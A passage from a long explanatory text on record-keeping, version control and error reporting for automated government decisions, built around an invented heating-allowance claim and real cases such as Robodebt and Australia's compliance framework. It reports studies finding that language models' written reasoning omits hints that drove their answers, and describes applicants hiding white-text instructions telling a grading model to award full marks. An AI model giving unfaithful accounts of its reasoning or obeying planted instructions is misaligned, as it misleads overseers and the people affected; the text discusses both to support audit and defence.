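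Suppose the system recommends refusing the widow's claim, but the reviewer is a delegate with half an hour and access to the registers. Everything in this record is invented.

| Field | Entry | What it lets someone check |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Claim 26-004417, received 12 January 2026 | Whether the agency met its deadline |
| Legal provision | Section 4(1): the Secretary must pay if household income is below the ceiling. Delegation no. 22 | Whether the official had the power to decide |
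| Inputs, with source and time | Application, 12 January, 09:41: born 4 March 1951; comment, "I live on my pension alone". Pension register, 13 January, 02:10: €14,200. Tax register, 13 January, 02:10: €31,400, born 4 March 1957 | Whether the data were correct, current and hers |
| System version | Release 4.2, with matching tool 2.8, fraud model 7 and the rules of 1 December 2025 | Which software and rules produced the result |
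| Output | Household income €45,600: refuse. Fraud score 0.71: flag | What the system recommended before anyone intervened |
| Thresholds | Income ceiling €18,000. Match accepted from 0.90 (this one scored 0.93). Fraud flag from 0.60 | How close the result was |
| Person who saw it | Delegate 0417, 15 January, 10:04 to 10:33 | Who can answer questions about the review |
| What she saw | First screen: recommendation, income total and applicant's comment, but no match score. Opened the tax record at 10:09 and the pension record at 10:16 | Whether she had the evidence she needed |
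| Change and reasons | Refusal replaced with a grant at 10:31. "Tax record shows a different birth year. Without it, income is €14,200, below the ceiling." | Whether the override was justified |
| Notice | Grant letter posted 15 January, full text stored | What the applicant learned, and when |
| Follow-up | Fraud flag closed. Wrong match reported to the rules owner. First payment 22 January | Whether the correction took effect |

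The inputs need the most care, and the record must include a copy of each value the system used. If the agency had stored only the total of €45,600, nobody could tell which register the mistake came from. A link to the live tax register would not be enough either, because the tax office might have updated the entry by April. The threshold entry lets the rules owner see that a tolerance of 0.95 would have rejected the match.

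The entry on what the delegate saw is easy to leave out because the software runs without it. In this case, the entry shows that the screen hid the match score, so a colleague who trusted the total would have had no warning. Without it, an investigator might blame the colleague for a mistake that the screen's designer could have prevented.

Solozobov (*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, 2026) distinguishes between storing enough to replay a decision and storing enough to judge it. In one example, a fraud system lets a payment through because it scores 0.72 and reviews start at 0.75. Running the payment through the same model again gives the same result, but to judge the decision, an investigator also has to know why the threshold was 0.75 and whether it suited that type of payment. Similarly, replaying the widow's refusal would show only that the system was consistent. Solozobov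 is an independent researcher who assessed his scheme by analysis and hasn't tested it in an agency, but the distinction is useful for checking any proposed list of fields to record.

### Evidence about the whole process

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, a complete record of one person's debt could have shown the right employer data and correct arithmetic without the 2014 legal advice that the method of calculation did not fit the law. That advice was in the files of the people who designed the scheme.

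In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) call a process reviewable if the people running it keep the records that others need to assess every stage. They took the idea from English administrative law, in which judges generally examine how an official reached a decision rather than whether the outcome was right. A judge can often check whether a decision took account of irrelevant information by looking at the input data and the factors the designers chose, without an explanation of the model's inner workings.

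Their framework has four stages. The examples from the invented allowance are additions:

| Stage | Steps | Evidence for the allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Procurement, problem definition, impact assessment | Legal advice, the matching tool's contract, the reasons for hiring four reviewers |
| Model building | Data collection, preparation, training, testing | Which past investigations trained the fraud model, and its error rate by district |
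| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | Staff instructions, decision records, payments, complaints |
| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | Audit findings, and who received which documents |

Cobbe and colleagues stress recording what actually happens, because daily practice often differs from the manual. For example, the allowance's manual might require reviewers to open the tax register for every refusal, while the records showed that they opened it for one in ten. They also warn against storing everything, because an investigator can't find the relevant facts in a mass of data. The information should be accurate, proportionate, comprehensible and relevant to the people likely to ask for it.

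The framework lets the people who run the process choose which records to keep. This is a weakness when they would rather not have a record, as happened in Robodebt, where legal advice was left in draft. A court or auditor can ask for missing documents only if it knows they should exist, so an outside body should set the minimum list of required records. Cobbe and colleagues accept that records achieve little unless somebody has the power to act on them.

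A provenance graph links the items in these records to show which data, steps and people produced each output. The World Wide Web Consortium published a standard format for such graphs in 2013. The format distinguishes things such as documents and figures, activities that use or produce them, and agents responsible for the activities. An investigator could trace the recommendation on the widow's claim back to the income test, the total of €45,600, the matching step and then the tax record of a woman born in 1957.

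Staff can also follow the graph forwards, from a source to the decisions that used it. If the tax office sent an outdated file and the system used it for three working days, at 400 applications a day, following the links would identify all 1,200 affected. A search through separate case files could take weeks. However, the graph shows only that the tax record contributed to the total, so somebody still has to notice that the record describes a different woman.

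### Houston's teachers and Dutch farm permits

Two court rulings from May 2017 concerned calculations that the people affected couldn't check. Houston's school district scored teachers with a secret formula owned by the company SAS. The formula compared the progress of each teacher's pupils in standardised tests with the state average. Ratings depended on cut-offs, so a teacher with an index of −2.01 was in a lower category than one with −1.99. The district aimed to retain no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

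According to the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the district neither checked the scores nor paid anyone else to check them. The district conceded that teachers could not reproduce their own scores. The teachers' expert witness could not reproduce them either, despite seeing far more of the code than a teacher could.

The scores also depended on one another. The district had told teachers it could not correct one score without paying to rerun the analysis for everyone, which might change every other teacher's report. The judge criticised this "house-of-cards fragility", because a teacher would need the data behind all the scores to verify her own. This matters for any system that ranks people. The widow's income test depends only on her own data and the ceiling, but if the agency ranked hardship claims, each record would need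 to include the whole list as it stood that day.

The judge relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers fired over drug tests. Their samples no longer existed, so they could not have them retested, and the appeals court overturned the dismissals. The district objected that the constitution did not entitle teachers to SAS's trade secrets. The judge agreed, but concluded that a public body that can't reveal how it reaches such decisions must change its policy. He rejected the teachers' arguments that the scores were irrational or too vague. By this reasoning, governments may use imprecise tools if the people affected can check how the tools were applied.

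The ruling was not a final judgment, and the case ended in a settlement that October (Education Week, 2017). According to the union's press release, reproduced in *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston* (Ravitch, 2017), the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on these scores as long as the teachers could not independently test or challenge them.

The Dutch case was about permits for farms near nature reserves. Regulations required officials to calculate each farm's nitrogen pollution with the AERIUS program, according to *Uitspraak 201600614/1/R2* (2017), a ruling by the Raad van State (Council of State), the country's highest general administrative court. The permits also relied on a national programme that let farms expand because total pollution was expected to fall.

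AERIUS was public, and its website had 190 fact sheets. But *Geautomatiseerde besluitvorming in het omgevingsrecht* (Benhadi, 2019) lists ten of the gaps that the court still found. For example, the government had not published the calculations behind its exemption for projects adding less than 0.05 mol (about 0.7 grams) of nitrogen per hectare a year, or explained how it arrived at the percentage of farms it expected would close.

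The court held that the ministers had to publish the choices, data and assumptions fully, in time and on their own initiative, so that other parties could examine them, or have an expert do so, and contest them with reasons. Otherwise those parties would face a "black box" and be at a disadvantage in court. The duty fell on the ministers, who controlled the assumptions, even though provinces granted the permits. A benefits agency that uses another department's risk score should therefore get the choices, data and assumptions behind the score before relying on it.

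Benhadi describes a 2015 case about road noise in which a minister argued that the data were too bulky to attach and that an expert could make an appointment to see them. The court told the minister to attach the data, provide them digitally or, if neither was possible, state in the report where people could inspect them. *Netherlands* (2026) notes that the court considered AERIUS again in July 2018, and Tilburg University's *Algorithmic government* reports that Dutch administrative courts have applied the 2017 test since.

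By this standard, the invented agency would publish its matching tolerance and the tests behind it before anyone appealed. The fraud model is harder to disclose, because publishing its exact cut-off could help dishonest applicants avoid a check. The agency could publish only the kinds of data the model uses and give the cut-off to the court and the auditor. Applicants would then know less than the AERIUS test requires, so the agency should not base a refusal on the fraud score alone.

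### Duties to keep records

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment asks departments whether the audit trail identifies the legal authority, the main decision points, the authorised decision-maker and the exact system version used for each decision. It also asks whether the trail can help produce the notice and whether the department logs overrides. Several of these questions closely resemble items on the checklist in the Australian guide, whose first edition appeared in 2007.

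Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system works. Articles 19 and 26 require the supplier and the agency using the system to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

| Source | What it covers | How long | If the agency falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
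| Canada: impact assessment | Authority, decision points, decision-maker, version, overrides | The questions set no period | It loses mitigation points, though the directive separately requires it to document decisions |
| EU: AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Events that help to identify risks and monitor the system | An appropriate period, at least six months | It breaks the law, once the high-risk duties apply |
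| Australia: Ombudsman's guide | Who created, changed, viewed and decided, with times; reasoning on discretion; changes to the system | Plan for archiving and continued access | Nothing directly, because the checklist is not mandatory |

The Australian guide covers more of the widow's record than the other two documents, although it has the least legal force. In it, the Commonwealth Ombudsman recommends that the audit trail start with the legal authority and that the system collect the decision-maker's reasoning wherever she uses discretion. An agency could probably comply with Article 12 of the EU AI Act while storing none of the delegate's reasons. The Act sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as faces. None of the three documents clearly provides for keeping a copy of what the reviewer saw.

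Six months is too short a time for a benefits agency to keep logs. If it refused a claim in January and deleted the logs in July, an applicant who was granted a late appeal hearing in August would find part of the evidence gone. In 2017, the Houston court was still examining scores from 2011. The agency should keep a record until the last date for an appeal or court claim has passed, and longer if a case is under way.

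### Language models

If a language model summarises the widow's file, the record should also include the model's name and version, its settings, the agency's standing instructions, the case handler's question and the full answer. Many of these tools first search the agency's documents and pass selected extracts to the model, so the record should list those extracts too. If the summary omits the widow's comment about living on her pension, the agency can use the list to check whether the search missed the comment or the model left it out, and so which part to fix.

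The agency has to store the answer word for word, because the model may not produce it again. Most models choose each word partly at random, and the answers can still vary with the randomness turned off. In 2025 Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent a model the same request 1,000 times with the randomness off and got 80 different answers. The main cause was that servers process requests in batches of varying size, which slightly changes the rounding in the calculations. The researchers removed the variation by rewriting some of the software, but an agency that rents a model as an online service usually can't do that.

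A model's explanation of its answer may also leave out what produced it. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions after examples in which the right answer was always A. The models tended to choose A, and their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025 researchers at the AI company Anthropic put hints in questions. When the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Newer models may do better, but an agency can't assume so in a case that affects someone's income.

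The record should therefore store a model's stated reasons as part of its output, not as the cause of the decision. To find out whether the income figure mattered, staff can change it, run the request several times and compare the answers. People also give reasons that didn't drive their decisions, but a tribunal can question the delegate, and anyone can check her reason against the birth year on the tax record. The notice should give the provision and facts she relied on, and the model's description of its own reasoning can't replace them.

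Records become less complete as systems become more complicated. Solozobov judges that a fixed-rule system supplies five of his six groups of fields by design. For AI agents that split a task and pass parts of it to other programs, he found that none of the six could be filled completely. His scoring is theoretical, but it gives an agency another reason to leave the income test to ordinary rules.

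### Privacy, cost and staff surveillance

The widow's record contains the income and birth date of a woman who never applied for anything. The agency needs both to prove the mistake but should hide them in any copy it gives the widow. It should store only the values the system used, not the stranger's whole tax file. Cobbe and colleagues warn that such records can harm vulnerable people if they leak and may attract police or surveillance agencies. They recommend access controls and a log of everyone who opens the records. When the time for challenges ends, the agency could also delete the screen copies and fraud scores and keep only the result, provision and reasons.

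Storage is cheap. If each case took up 5 megabytes (an invented figure), including copies of screens and letters, 100,000 records a year would take up 500 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Staff time costs far more. If officials spent 15 minutes filling in each record, they would need 25,000 hours a year, the work of about 17 reviewers. The software should therefore fill in everything except the reasons. Writing the reasons for 2,000 overrides, at ten minutes each, would take about 333 hours, less than a quarter of a reviewer's year.

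A large national system might have to store less. Solozobov suggests brief records for some decisions, fuller ones for a sample and complete ones for the rest. For the allowance, the agency could skip storing screen copies for grants that no person reviewed. It should still keep the inputs, because a household later accused of receiving a wrong grant will need to show what it declared.

The record also shows when the delegate opened the file, what she read and how long she took. A court may want this evidence, as Uber discovered when it could not show that its employees' reviews were real. Managers may want it for ranking reviewers by speed, and a reviewer who expects that will hurry. The times don't prove that the delegate was reading, because she could have left the file open during lunch. Solozobov accepts that his records can't distinguish a real review from a ceremonial one.

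A record of which documents a reviewer opened and what she found in them is better evidence of her review than her typing speed or a film of her screen, and it intrudes less. The agency could let managers see review times for the whole team, but allow access to an individual's times only for an appeal, an audit or a specific complaint. It should tell staff these rules before the system starts, and the log of who opened the records would show whether managers followed them.

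## Tracking versions of models, rules and law

The decision record for the widow's claim lists release 4.2 of the allowance software. That number helps an appeal body in April only if the agency still knows what release 4.2 contained in January and whether the law at the time allowed what the software did. Australian agencies unlawfully cancelled the income support of 964 people because they did not update their software when the law changed.

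### What a version has to cover

Programmers usually number only the code. In the invented heating allowance, a change to any of these parts could alter who gets the money:

| Part | In the allowance | A change that matters |
|---|---|---|
| Rule code or model weights | The income test, fraud model 7 | The team retrains the model on new investigations |
| Thresholds | Fraud flag from 0.60 | Someone lowers it to 0.50 |
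| Prompts | Standing instructions to a language model that summarises files | A request for shorter summaries makes it drop applicants' comments |
| Reference data | Register extracts, income ceilings | The tax office changes how it writes dates of birth |
| Reviewer's screen | The recommendation, income total and comment | A redesign moves the comment to a second tab |
| Letters and staff guidance | The refusal notice | The notice still describes a rule the agency has dropped |
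| Law in force | Section 4(1), the hardship provision | Parliament replaces "must" with "may" |

If reviewers catch 60% of wrong refusals in May and 40% in June, the agency needs to know whether the reviewers' screen changed between those months. One release number should cover the whole combination. Otherwise, an investigator would have to search seven separate version histories to work out what was in use at 10:04 on 15 January.

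The record of an automated decision should show both the software release that ran and the date of the law it applied, because their dates can differ. A claim made in December and decided in March may fall under December's income ceiling, although March's software processes it. If a programmer overwrites last year's ceiling with this year's, the software will apply the wrong ceiling to any claim that still falls under the old one.

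### A change, step by step

If the widow's wrong match leads the rules owner to propose raising the matching tolerance from 0.90 to 0.95, the change request should state what would change, why, and which parts of the release it would affect. A new Act or court ruling should also lead to a request, even if everyone expects the software to stay the same, so that somebody has to check whether it needs to change and sign the answer.

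A lawyer checks the request next. She needs a description of how software and staff reach a result together, because she can't tell from a proposal's wording where the software acts without a person.

The team then runs past claims through both the current release and the proposed one. In a hypothetical test where 140 of 10,000 claims came out differently, an official could review all 140 in 70 hours and find out whether the change corrects more errors than it introduces. Matching results on the other 9,860 are only weak evidence that those results are correct, because both releases may make the same mistake. The test therefore also needs cases whose answers somebody has worked out from the Act, like the planted files used to test reviewers.

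If the accountable official approves the change, release 4.3 goes live at a recorded time. By then, the old release will have matched some claims that have not yet been decided. The safest course is to match them again.

The agency can also use the test's 1.4% rate to predict that about 28 of the first week's 2,000 claims will come out differently than under the old release. It can check this by running the old release in the background that week without using its results. If 90 claims differ, the test missed something.

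Rolling back to an earlier release is quick if the agency has kept all of that release's parts. This fixes a coding fault, but not a failure to implement a new law, because the earlier release applies the old law. In that case, the agency has to stop the affected decisions or make them by hand.

Putting every monthly retraining through all these steps might discourage an agency from retraining at all. For medical devices that use AI, the US Food and Drug Administration can authorise a manufacturer's plan for future changes in advance, including the tests each change must pass. An accountable official could similarly pre-approve routine retraining of the fraud model, provided no district's flag rate moves by more than an agreed amount.

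### Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework

Since July 2018, Australians who receive unemployment benefits have had to meet "mutual obligations", such as attending appointments and applying for jobs, under the Targeted Compliance Framework. People who miss these obligations without a valid reason collect demerits, and enough demerits put them in the Penalty Zone. In that zone, the first failure without a reasonable excuse costs a week's payment and the second costs two weeks'. After the third, the payment stops, and the person must wait four weeks and apply again. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy, and Services Australia applies the penalties.

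Until 8 April 2022, the law stated that the Secretary of the department "must" reduce or cancel the payment of someone who persistently failed to meet requirements without a reasonable excuse. An amendment that took effect that day changed "must" to "may", so an officer who rejected an excuse now also had to consider whether cancellation was the right response. The government's commentary on the bill explained that a penalty might be inappropriate if, for example, someone missed a morning appointment but attended later that day.

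The software did not change after the amendment. When an officer rejected an excuse and recorded the failure, the system immediately cancelled the payment, as it had since 2018. Officers judged each excuse, but they didn't consider the new question that the amendment had added, and the software gave them no step at which to answer it.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) traces the mistake to the drafting of the bill. DEWR wanted the law to fit its existing practice better, so it expected no change to its processes. Its policy staff assumed its lawyers knew how the automation worked, while the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood what the new wording implied.

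In April 2021 Services Australia asked what removing "must" would mean and said it was "critically important" to meet. After the meeting, DEWR wrote that it expected no changes to policy or process, and the Ombudsman found no further objection from Services Australia. The government introduced the bill a month later.

Quality checks missed the error because they were based on the same belief. DEWR tested software releases against its business rules, and the Ombudsman could not establish that these tests also compared the system with the Act. Services Australia's checkers looked for decisions that the legislation did not support, but the agency thought the legislation supported automatic cancellation.

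The Ombudsman's guide advises agencies to test a system against the legislation, repeat the test whenever they modify the system, and keep monitoring it. In April 2022 the law changed but nobody modified the system, so a rule to test after each modification would not have led to a test. An agency would have had to run one if it treated a change in the law as a new version of the system.

Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on something else. DEWR took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice and received a draft in March 2024. The Secretary paused the cancellations on 4 July without announcing it, and DEWR briefed the Ombudsman in late November. The Ombudsman found that DEWR knew enough in March to act well before July, and that by waiting it had passed the risk to job seekers. Another 45 people lost their payments automatically after the pause, under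 a related provision that DEWR did not stop using until 24 September.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (December 2025) reports 985 unlawful cancellations affecting the 964 people. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, but on average 16% of the people using the employment service.

The same software also had ordinary faults. In April 2020 DEWR's technical staff found that since 2018 the software had been keeping people in the Penalty Zone too long, and in 2021 they found another fault with the same effect. The two faults affected 1,165 people, and DEWR did not release corrections until August and September 2023. The corrections caused a third fault, which left people in the Penalty Zone after their demerits had been removed and wrongly imposed 99 penalties on 73 people. A test set that included removed demerits would probably have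 caught this fault before release. In June 2025 the consultancy Deloitte concluded, after a review, that it could not give assurance about the system's decisions.

The agencies also did not update all the material affected by the pause. In February 2025, seven months after cancellations had stopped, a Services Australia letter still warned that another failure could cancel the recipient's payment. DEWR did not revise its guidelines for employment service providers until June. This is partly why each version should include letters and guidance.

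DEWR accepted all seven recommendations in the August report, and Services Australia accepted the five that concerned it. DEWR's Secretary, Duggan, reported in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that the two agencies now have a protocol setting out who must consult whom when legislation changes.

The December report found that DEWR's approach to compensation was not fair or reasonable, partly because it expected people to find old evidence about an error the agencies had made. By 1 December 2025, DEWR had recommended A$936,125 for 651 people, and 604 had received their money. DEWR accepted the recommendations addressed to it. Services Australia declined one recommendation, that job seekers should ideally have five days to respond before an automatic suspension, because it considered this a policy matter for DEWR.

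The government then funded human decision-makers and system repairs at a cost of A$44 million, according to The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026). Two other paused powers, including the one used for the 45 late cancellations, resumed on 26 October 2026, according to DEWR. The Antipoverty Centre objected in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026) that DEWR had not shown how its processes would prevent unlawful decisions. It added that, in a single year before the pause, more than 80,000 payments were cancelled under the rules about to resume.

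The power that the 2022 amendment changed is still paused, and Duggan expects it to return in the first quarter of 2027. If it does, the agencies will have taken nearly five years to put a one-word change into practice. The 2022 Act also required the Secretary to issue a Digital Protections Framework with rules on matters such as natural justice and freedom from bias, but the framework is still a draft.

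SBS News' *Thousands owed after Services Australia applied child support laws incorrectly* describes another case at the agency. For six years it refused child support to parents who had less than 35% of their children's care, although it had known since 2019 that this was unlawful. At least 16,600 people were affected. Officials thought the law had unintended consequences, because it could make the main carer pay the other parent. The Ombudsman agreed about the consequences but said that officials should have escalated the problem instead of choosing which parts of the law to follow. Better version control would not have helped, because officials already knew that the system and the law differed.

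### Replaying old cases

In a replay, staff run an old case through the release that decided it, using the inputs stored in the decision record. If the result matches the recorded one, they probably have everything that produced it. They can then change one part at a time to see which part affected the result. For the widow's claim, changing only the matching tolerance to 0.95 would change the recommendation from refusal to grant.

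This works well for fixed rules if the agency keeps the old release in a form that still runs. Software often depends on a particular operating system and other programs, so staff should replay a few old cases every year to check that the old release still works.

An agency may be unable to replay a past decision if the model that made it keeps learning. If a fraud model adjusted its weights after every investigation, the weights that scored a claim on Tuesday might no longer exist on Wednesday. The agency could save a copy at every update, but it is simpler to freeze the model between releases and retrain it, say, once a month. It would then have 12 versions a year to store and could test each one before using it.

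A supplier's model can also change without any action by the agency. Companies that offer language models online often sell them under a general name, which always leads to the newest version. They also sell dated versions, which stay fixed until the company retires them. If an agency uses the general name, its model can change without a request, legal check or test.

Versions of the same model can perform very differently. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. The March version correctly judged whether a number was prime 84% of the time, and the June version 51%. The June version did better on some other tasks.

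Contract terms on notice of changes and access to old versions are the main protection. An agency can also send the model the same test files every morning and check whether the answers vary more than usual. A sudden shift shows roughly when the model changed, and so which cases to look at, though detecting it doesn't restore the old version.

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) could not have decided who deserved compensation for cancelled payments by replaying the decisions. The old software would have cancelled every payment again, and no release contained the officer's judgement that was missing. DEWR instead had to estimate what an officer would have decided up to three years earlier, using records kept for other purposes. When its systems held too little information, it asked the job seekers for more, and only 54 of the 361 it asked sent any.

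### Finding the cases a faulty rule affected

Suppose the allowance's rules of 1 December 2025 wrongly count a one-off payment of pension arrears as regular income. The agency withdraws the rule after 106 days, at the end of 16 March. If the agency's 20,000 refusals are spread evenly over the year, about 5,800 fall in that period.

The agency replays those refusals with the corrected rule, and 6% of them, or 348, come out differently. At 30 minutes each, reviewing these takes 174 hours. How much work the correction takes depends on what the agency has stored:

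| What the agency has | Refusals to review | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| The release behind each decision, and the inputs to replay it | 348 | 174 |
| Only the dates when the rule was live | 5,800 | 2,900 |
| Neither | 20,000 | 10,000 |

The seven reviewers who handle refusals could finish the 348 cases in a little over four working days. Reopening all 20,000 would take them most of a year. Nobody would review new refusals during that time, and some of the 348 households would not get their winter heating money until the following winter.

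People probably apply for heating money mostly in the cold months. If half the year's refusals fell within the 106 days, the agency would have to replay 10,000 refusals and spend 300 hours reviewing 600 of them. Version data would still save most of the work.

If the records contained only total incomes, staff would have to reopen all 5,800 files to find the arrears. The agency should also check that the fault began on 1 December by replaying a sample of November's refusals. In the Australian system, a fault that technical staff found in 2020 dated from 2018.

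This faulty rule could only cause the agency to wrongly refuse applications. If a rule had ignored some income instead, the agency would also need to replay about 23,000 grants and then decide whether to ask anyone for money back.

### Proving which version ran

A release number in a decision record is only the agency's own statement of which version it used. A technician could change a threshold on the live system without updating the number. Software can reduce this risk by calculating a fingerprint of the live release (a short code like those in a hash chain) and comparing it with the approved release's fingerprint. But an applicant's lawyer would still have to trust the agency's computers to calculate the fingerprint correctly.

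*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a way for outsiders to check a research funder's use of a language model to help score proposals. The funder wants to keep the model and its scoring criteria secret so that applicants can't tailor their proposals to them. Applicants want evidence that the funder used the model and criteria it had declared, and that nobody altered the proposal or the scores.

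Remote attestation lets an auditor check that a running model is the approved version. The model runs in a sealed area of the processor that even the computer's operator can't read. When it starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of the software and settings and signs it in a report, using a key that can be traced to the chip's manufacturer. The auditor checks the signature, compares the fingerprint with that of the approved version, and confirms that the report contains the response to a new challenge, so nobody can pass off an old report as new.

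Each proposal then gets a signed and dated bundle that links the model's output to fingerprints of the original file, the cleaned-up text the model received, the model and the criteria. The cleaning matters because an applicant could hide instructions in a document, such as white text telling the model to give full marks. The system logs anything that looks suspicious. A human panel makes the funding decision.

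The auditor never sees the model, but she still has to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever keeps the list of approved versions. Mathematical proofs that a computation ran correctly would remove the need to trust the chip, but Bicakci considers that they currently require too much computation for large language models. The cleaning also happens outside the sealed area, so the auditor depends on a separate log for it.

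For the heating allowance, attestation could show that matching tool 2.8 ran with a tolerance of 0.90, but not that the tax record belonged to another woman or what the delegate saw on her screen. An agency that runs its own fixed rules could get much of the benefit more cheaply by depositing the fingerprint of each approved release with the audit office and letting auditors inspect the live system unannounced. Attestation makes more sense when the software runs on a supplier's computers.

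Bicakci accepts that attestation doesn't show whether an evaluation was fair or correct. Attestation would not have exposed the error in the Australian cancellations, because the system cancelled those payments exactly as its business rules specified. An attested record of each cancellation could have confirmed that the approved version had run. To find the error, an auditor would also have needed to know when a lawyer had last compared that version with the Act.

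## Measuring and reporting performance

An agency that can prove which software release decided each claim still has to find out how often that release was wrong. Most governments with disclosure rules ask agencies to list their automated systems, but few ask for error rates. A household applying for a hypothetical heating allowance might therefore learn that software will check its income, but not that one refusal in ten is wrong.

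### What to count

A single accuracy figure does not show whom the errors affect. The invented system gets 96.4% of cases right, and that figure would be the same if all 3,600 of its errors were wrong refusals. The agency should report at least the measures below. The invented figures assume that reviewers read every refusal, correct 60% of the wrong ones and mistakenly overturn 2% of the right ones.

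| Measure | What to report for the allowance | Who needs it most |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 2,000 recommended by the system, 800 left after review | Accountable official, applicants |
| Wrong grants | 1,600 from the system, 360 added by reviewers | Accountable official, finance ministry |
| Differences between groups | Both error rates by district, age and disability | Accountable official, equality regulator |
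| Time to decide | The median, the slowest 5%, and the time to a correct decision | System owner, applicants |
| Override and reversal rates | 7.8% of refusals changed by reviewers, and the share of challenged decisions changed on review or appeal | Internal auditor |
| Incidents | Each fault, the number of people affected, and the days from discovery to repair | Accountable official, audit office |
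| Changes | Each release, with the error rates before and after it | Internal auditor |
| Cost | Software, staff, appeals, refunds and compensation | Parliament |

Agencies should report both how often reviewers override automated decisions and what share of deliberately planted errors they catch, because careless reviewers can change as many results as careful ones.

Each error rate also depends on what the agency divides by. The system's 2,000 wrong refusals are 10% of its refusals, but only 2.5% of the 80,400 households that were entitled to the money. An agency could truthfully publish either figure, and the choice can hide a difference between groups. Suppose the 100,000 applications come equally from two districts:

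| Before review (invented) | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Wrong refusals | 500 | 1,500 |
| Share of refusals that are wrong | 10% | 10% |
| Entitled households | 44,600 | 35,800 |
| Share of entitled households refused | 1.1% | 4.2% |

A report on the share of refusals that are wrong would show no regional difference, even though an entitled household in the south is almost four times as likely to be refused. The agency should publish both rates, because the first shows how reliable a refusal is and the second shows how likely an entitled applicant is to be refused.

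A model can also treat groups differently in use than it did in testing. Amsterdam built one to select welfare applications for investigation, and tests on past cases showed that it wrongly flagged migrants more often than others. The city adjusted the training data and tried the model on live applications in 2023. According to a 2025 investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often instead, and the city dropped it.

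### What speed and savings hide

If the allowance agency dismissed the seven reviewers who read refusals, it would decide claims faster and save 10,000 staff hours a year. It would also make 1,560 fewer grants, because nobody would override a refusal. At €300 per grant, another invented figure, payments would fall by €468,000, which the accounts would show as a saving. But €360,000 of that would be money that 1,200 households were entitled to.

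The agency would also have moved some of the work to applicants. If each of the 2,000 wrongly refused households spent five hours trying to find out what went wrong, together they would spend as much time as the reviewers used to.

Processing times have a similar defect. If the software refused the widow's claim after three days and she won her appeal in April, the usual statistic would be three days, even though she waited about three months for a correct decision.

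Judged by the money it recovered, Australia's Robodebt scheme looked productive until the government had to return the money and pay compensation.

### A random audit of 400 grants

Software approves grants of the allowance and nobody reads most of them, so the agency can only estimate how many are wrong. Suppose it can spare 200 hours, enough to review 400 grants fully. The internal auditor draws them at random from the complete list of 80,000, and reviewers find that eight are wrong, or 2%. A different sample would probably give a slightly different result, so the agency should publish a range alongside the 2% estimate.

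The usual choice is a 95% interval, which comes from a method that captures the true rate in about 95 audits out of 100. For rare errors, a formula that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927 works well:

interval = (p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of sampled grants that were wrong (0.02), n is the sample size (400) and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 1.0% to 3.9%, or roughly 800 to 3,100 of the 80,000 grants. If the true rate were 3.9%, the auditor would expect about 16 wrong grants in the sample and would rarely find as few as eight.

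The simpler textbook formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives a range of 0.6% to 3.4%, which understates the worst case by about 400 grants. If reviewers found no errors, the formula would give a range of zero to zero, wrongly implying certainty that every grant was right.

That defect matters most for small groups. Suppose 8,000 of the grants went to households with a disabled member. A random sample of 400 would include about 40 of them, and all 40 might be correct. If 7% of the group's grants were wrong, the chance of drawing 40 correct ones would be about 5% (0.93 to the power of 40). A sample of 40 with no errors is therefore still consistent with a true error rate of about 7%, more than three times the overall estimate. As a quick rule, when a sample has no errors, the highest plausible error rate is about three divided by the number of files. Ruling out a rate above 2% would take about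 150 files with no errors.

The auditor can draw extra files from the small group if she corrects for this when calculating the overall error rate. Another 360 files would take 180 hours and bring the group's sample to 400. Suppose 16 of these 400 are wrong (4%), along with seven of the 360 files from everyone else (1.9%). Adding them together gives 23 errors in 760 files, or 3.0%. This overstates the overall rate because the group makes up about half the sample but only a tenth of the grants. Weighting each part by its share of grants gives about 2.15%.

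The interval accounts only for random sampling, not for errors that reviewers miss or files they cannot find. If reviewers missed two in five of the wrong grants in the sample, the eight they found would imply a total of about 13, or 3.3% of the sample. If 20 of the 400 files were missing, the share of wrong grants in the sample could be anything from 2% to 7%, and the agency should report that range rather than quietly replace the missing files with others.

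Small audits are poor at showing progress. If an audit found eight wrong grants one year and four the next, the agency might announce that it had halved its errors, but chance alone could easily produce that difference.

The agency needs a similar audit of refusals, even though people have reviewed them, because reviewers miss some of the wrong ones. Official statistics often leave out wrongful refusals. The DWP estimates fraud and error in British benefits each year from a random sample of claims and reports overpayments and underpayments separately (3.3% and 0.4% of spending in 2024–25). But it samples people who are receiving a benefit, so the estimate misses anyone the department wrongly refused outright. Measuring both is practical, as the US Department of Labor already requires states to sample denied unemployment claims as well as paid ones.

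### Thresholds that make somebody act

Technical staff found that Australia's jobseeker compliance software was keeping people in the Penalty Zone too long, but the fault continued for more than three years after they found it. A monthly list of known faults, with the date each was found and the number of people affected, would have shown a senior official the delay about 40 times.

For the invented allowance, a workable reporting cycle might be:

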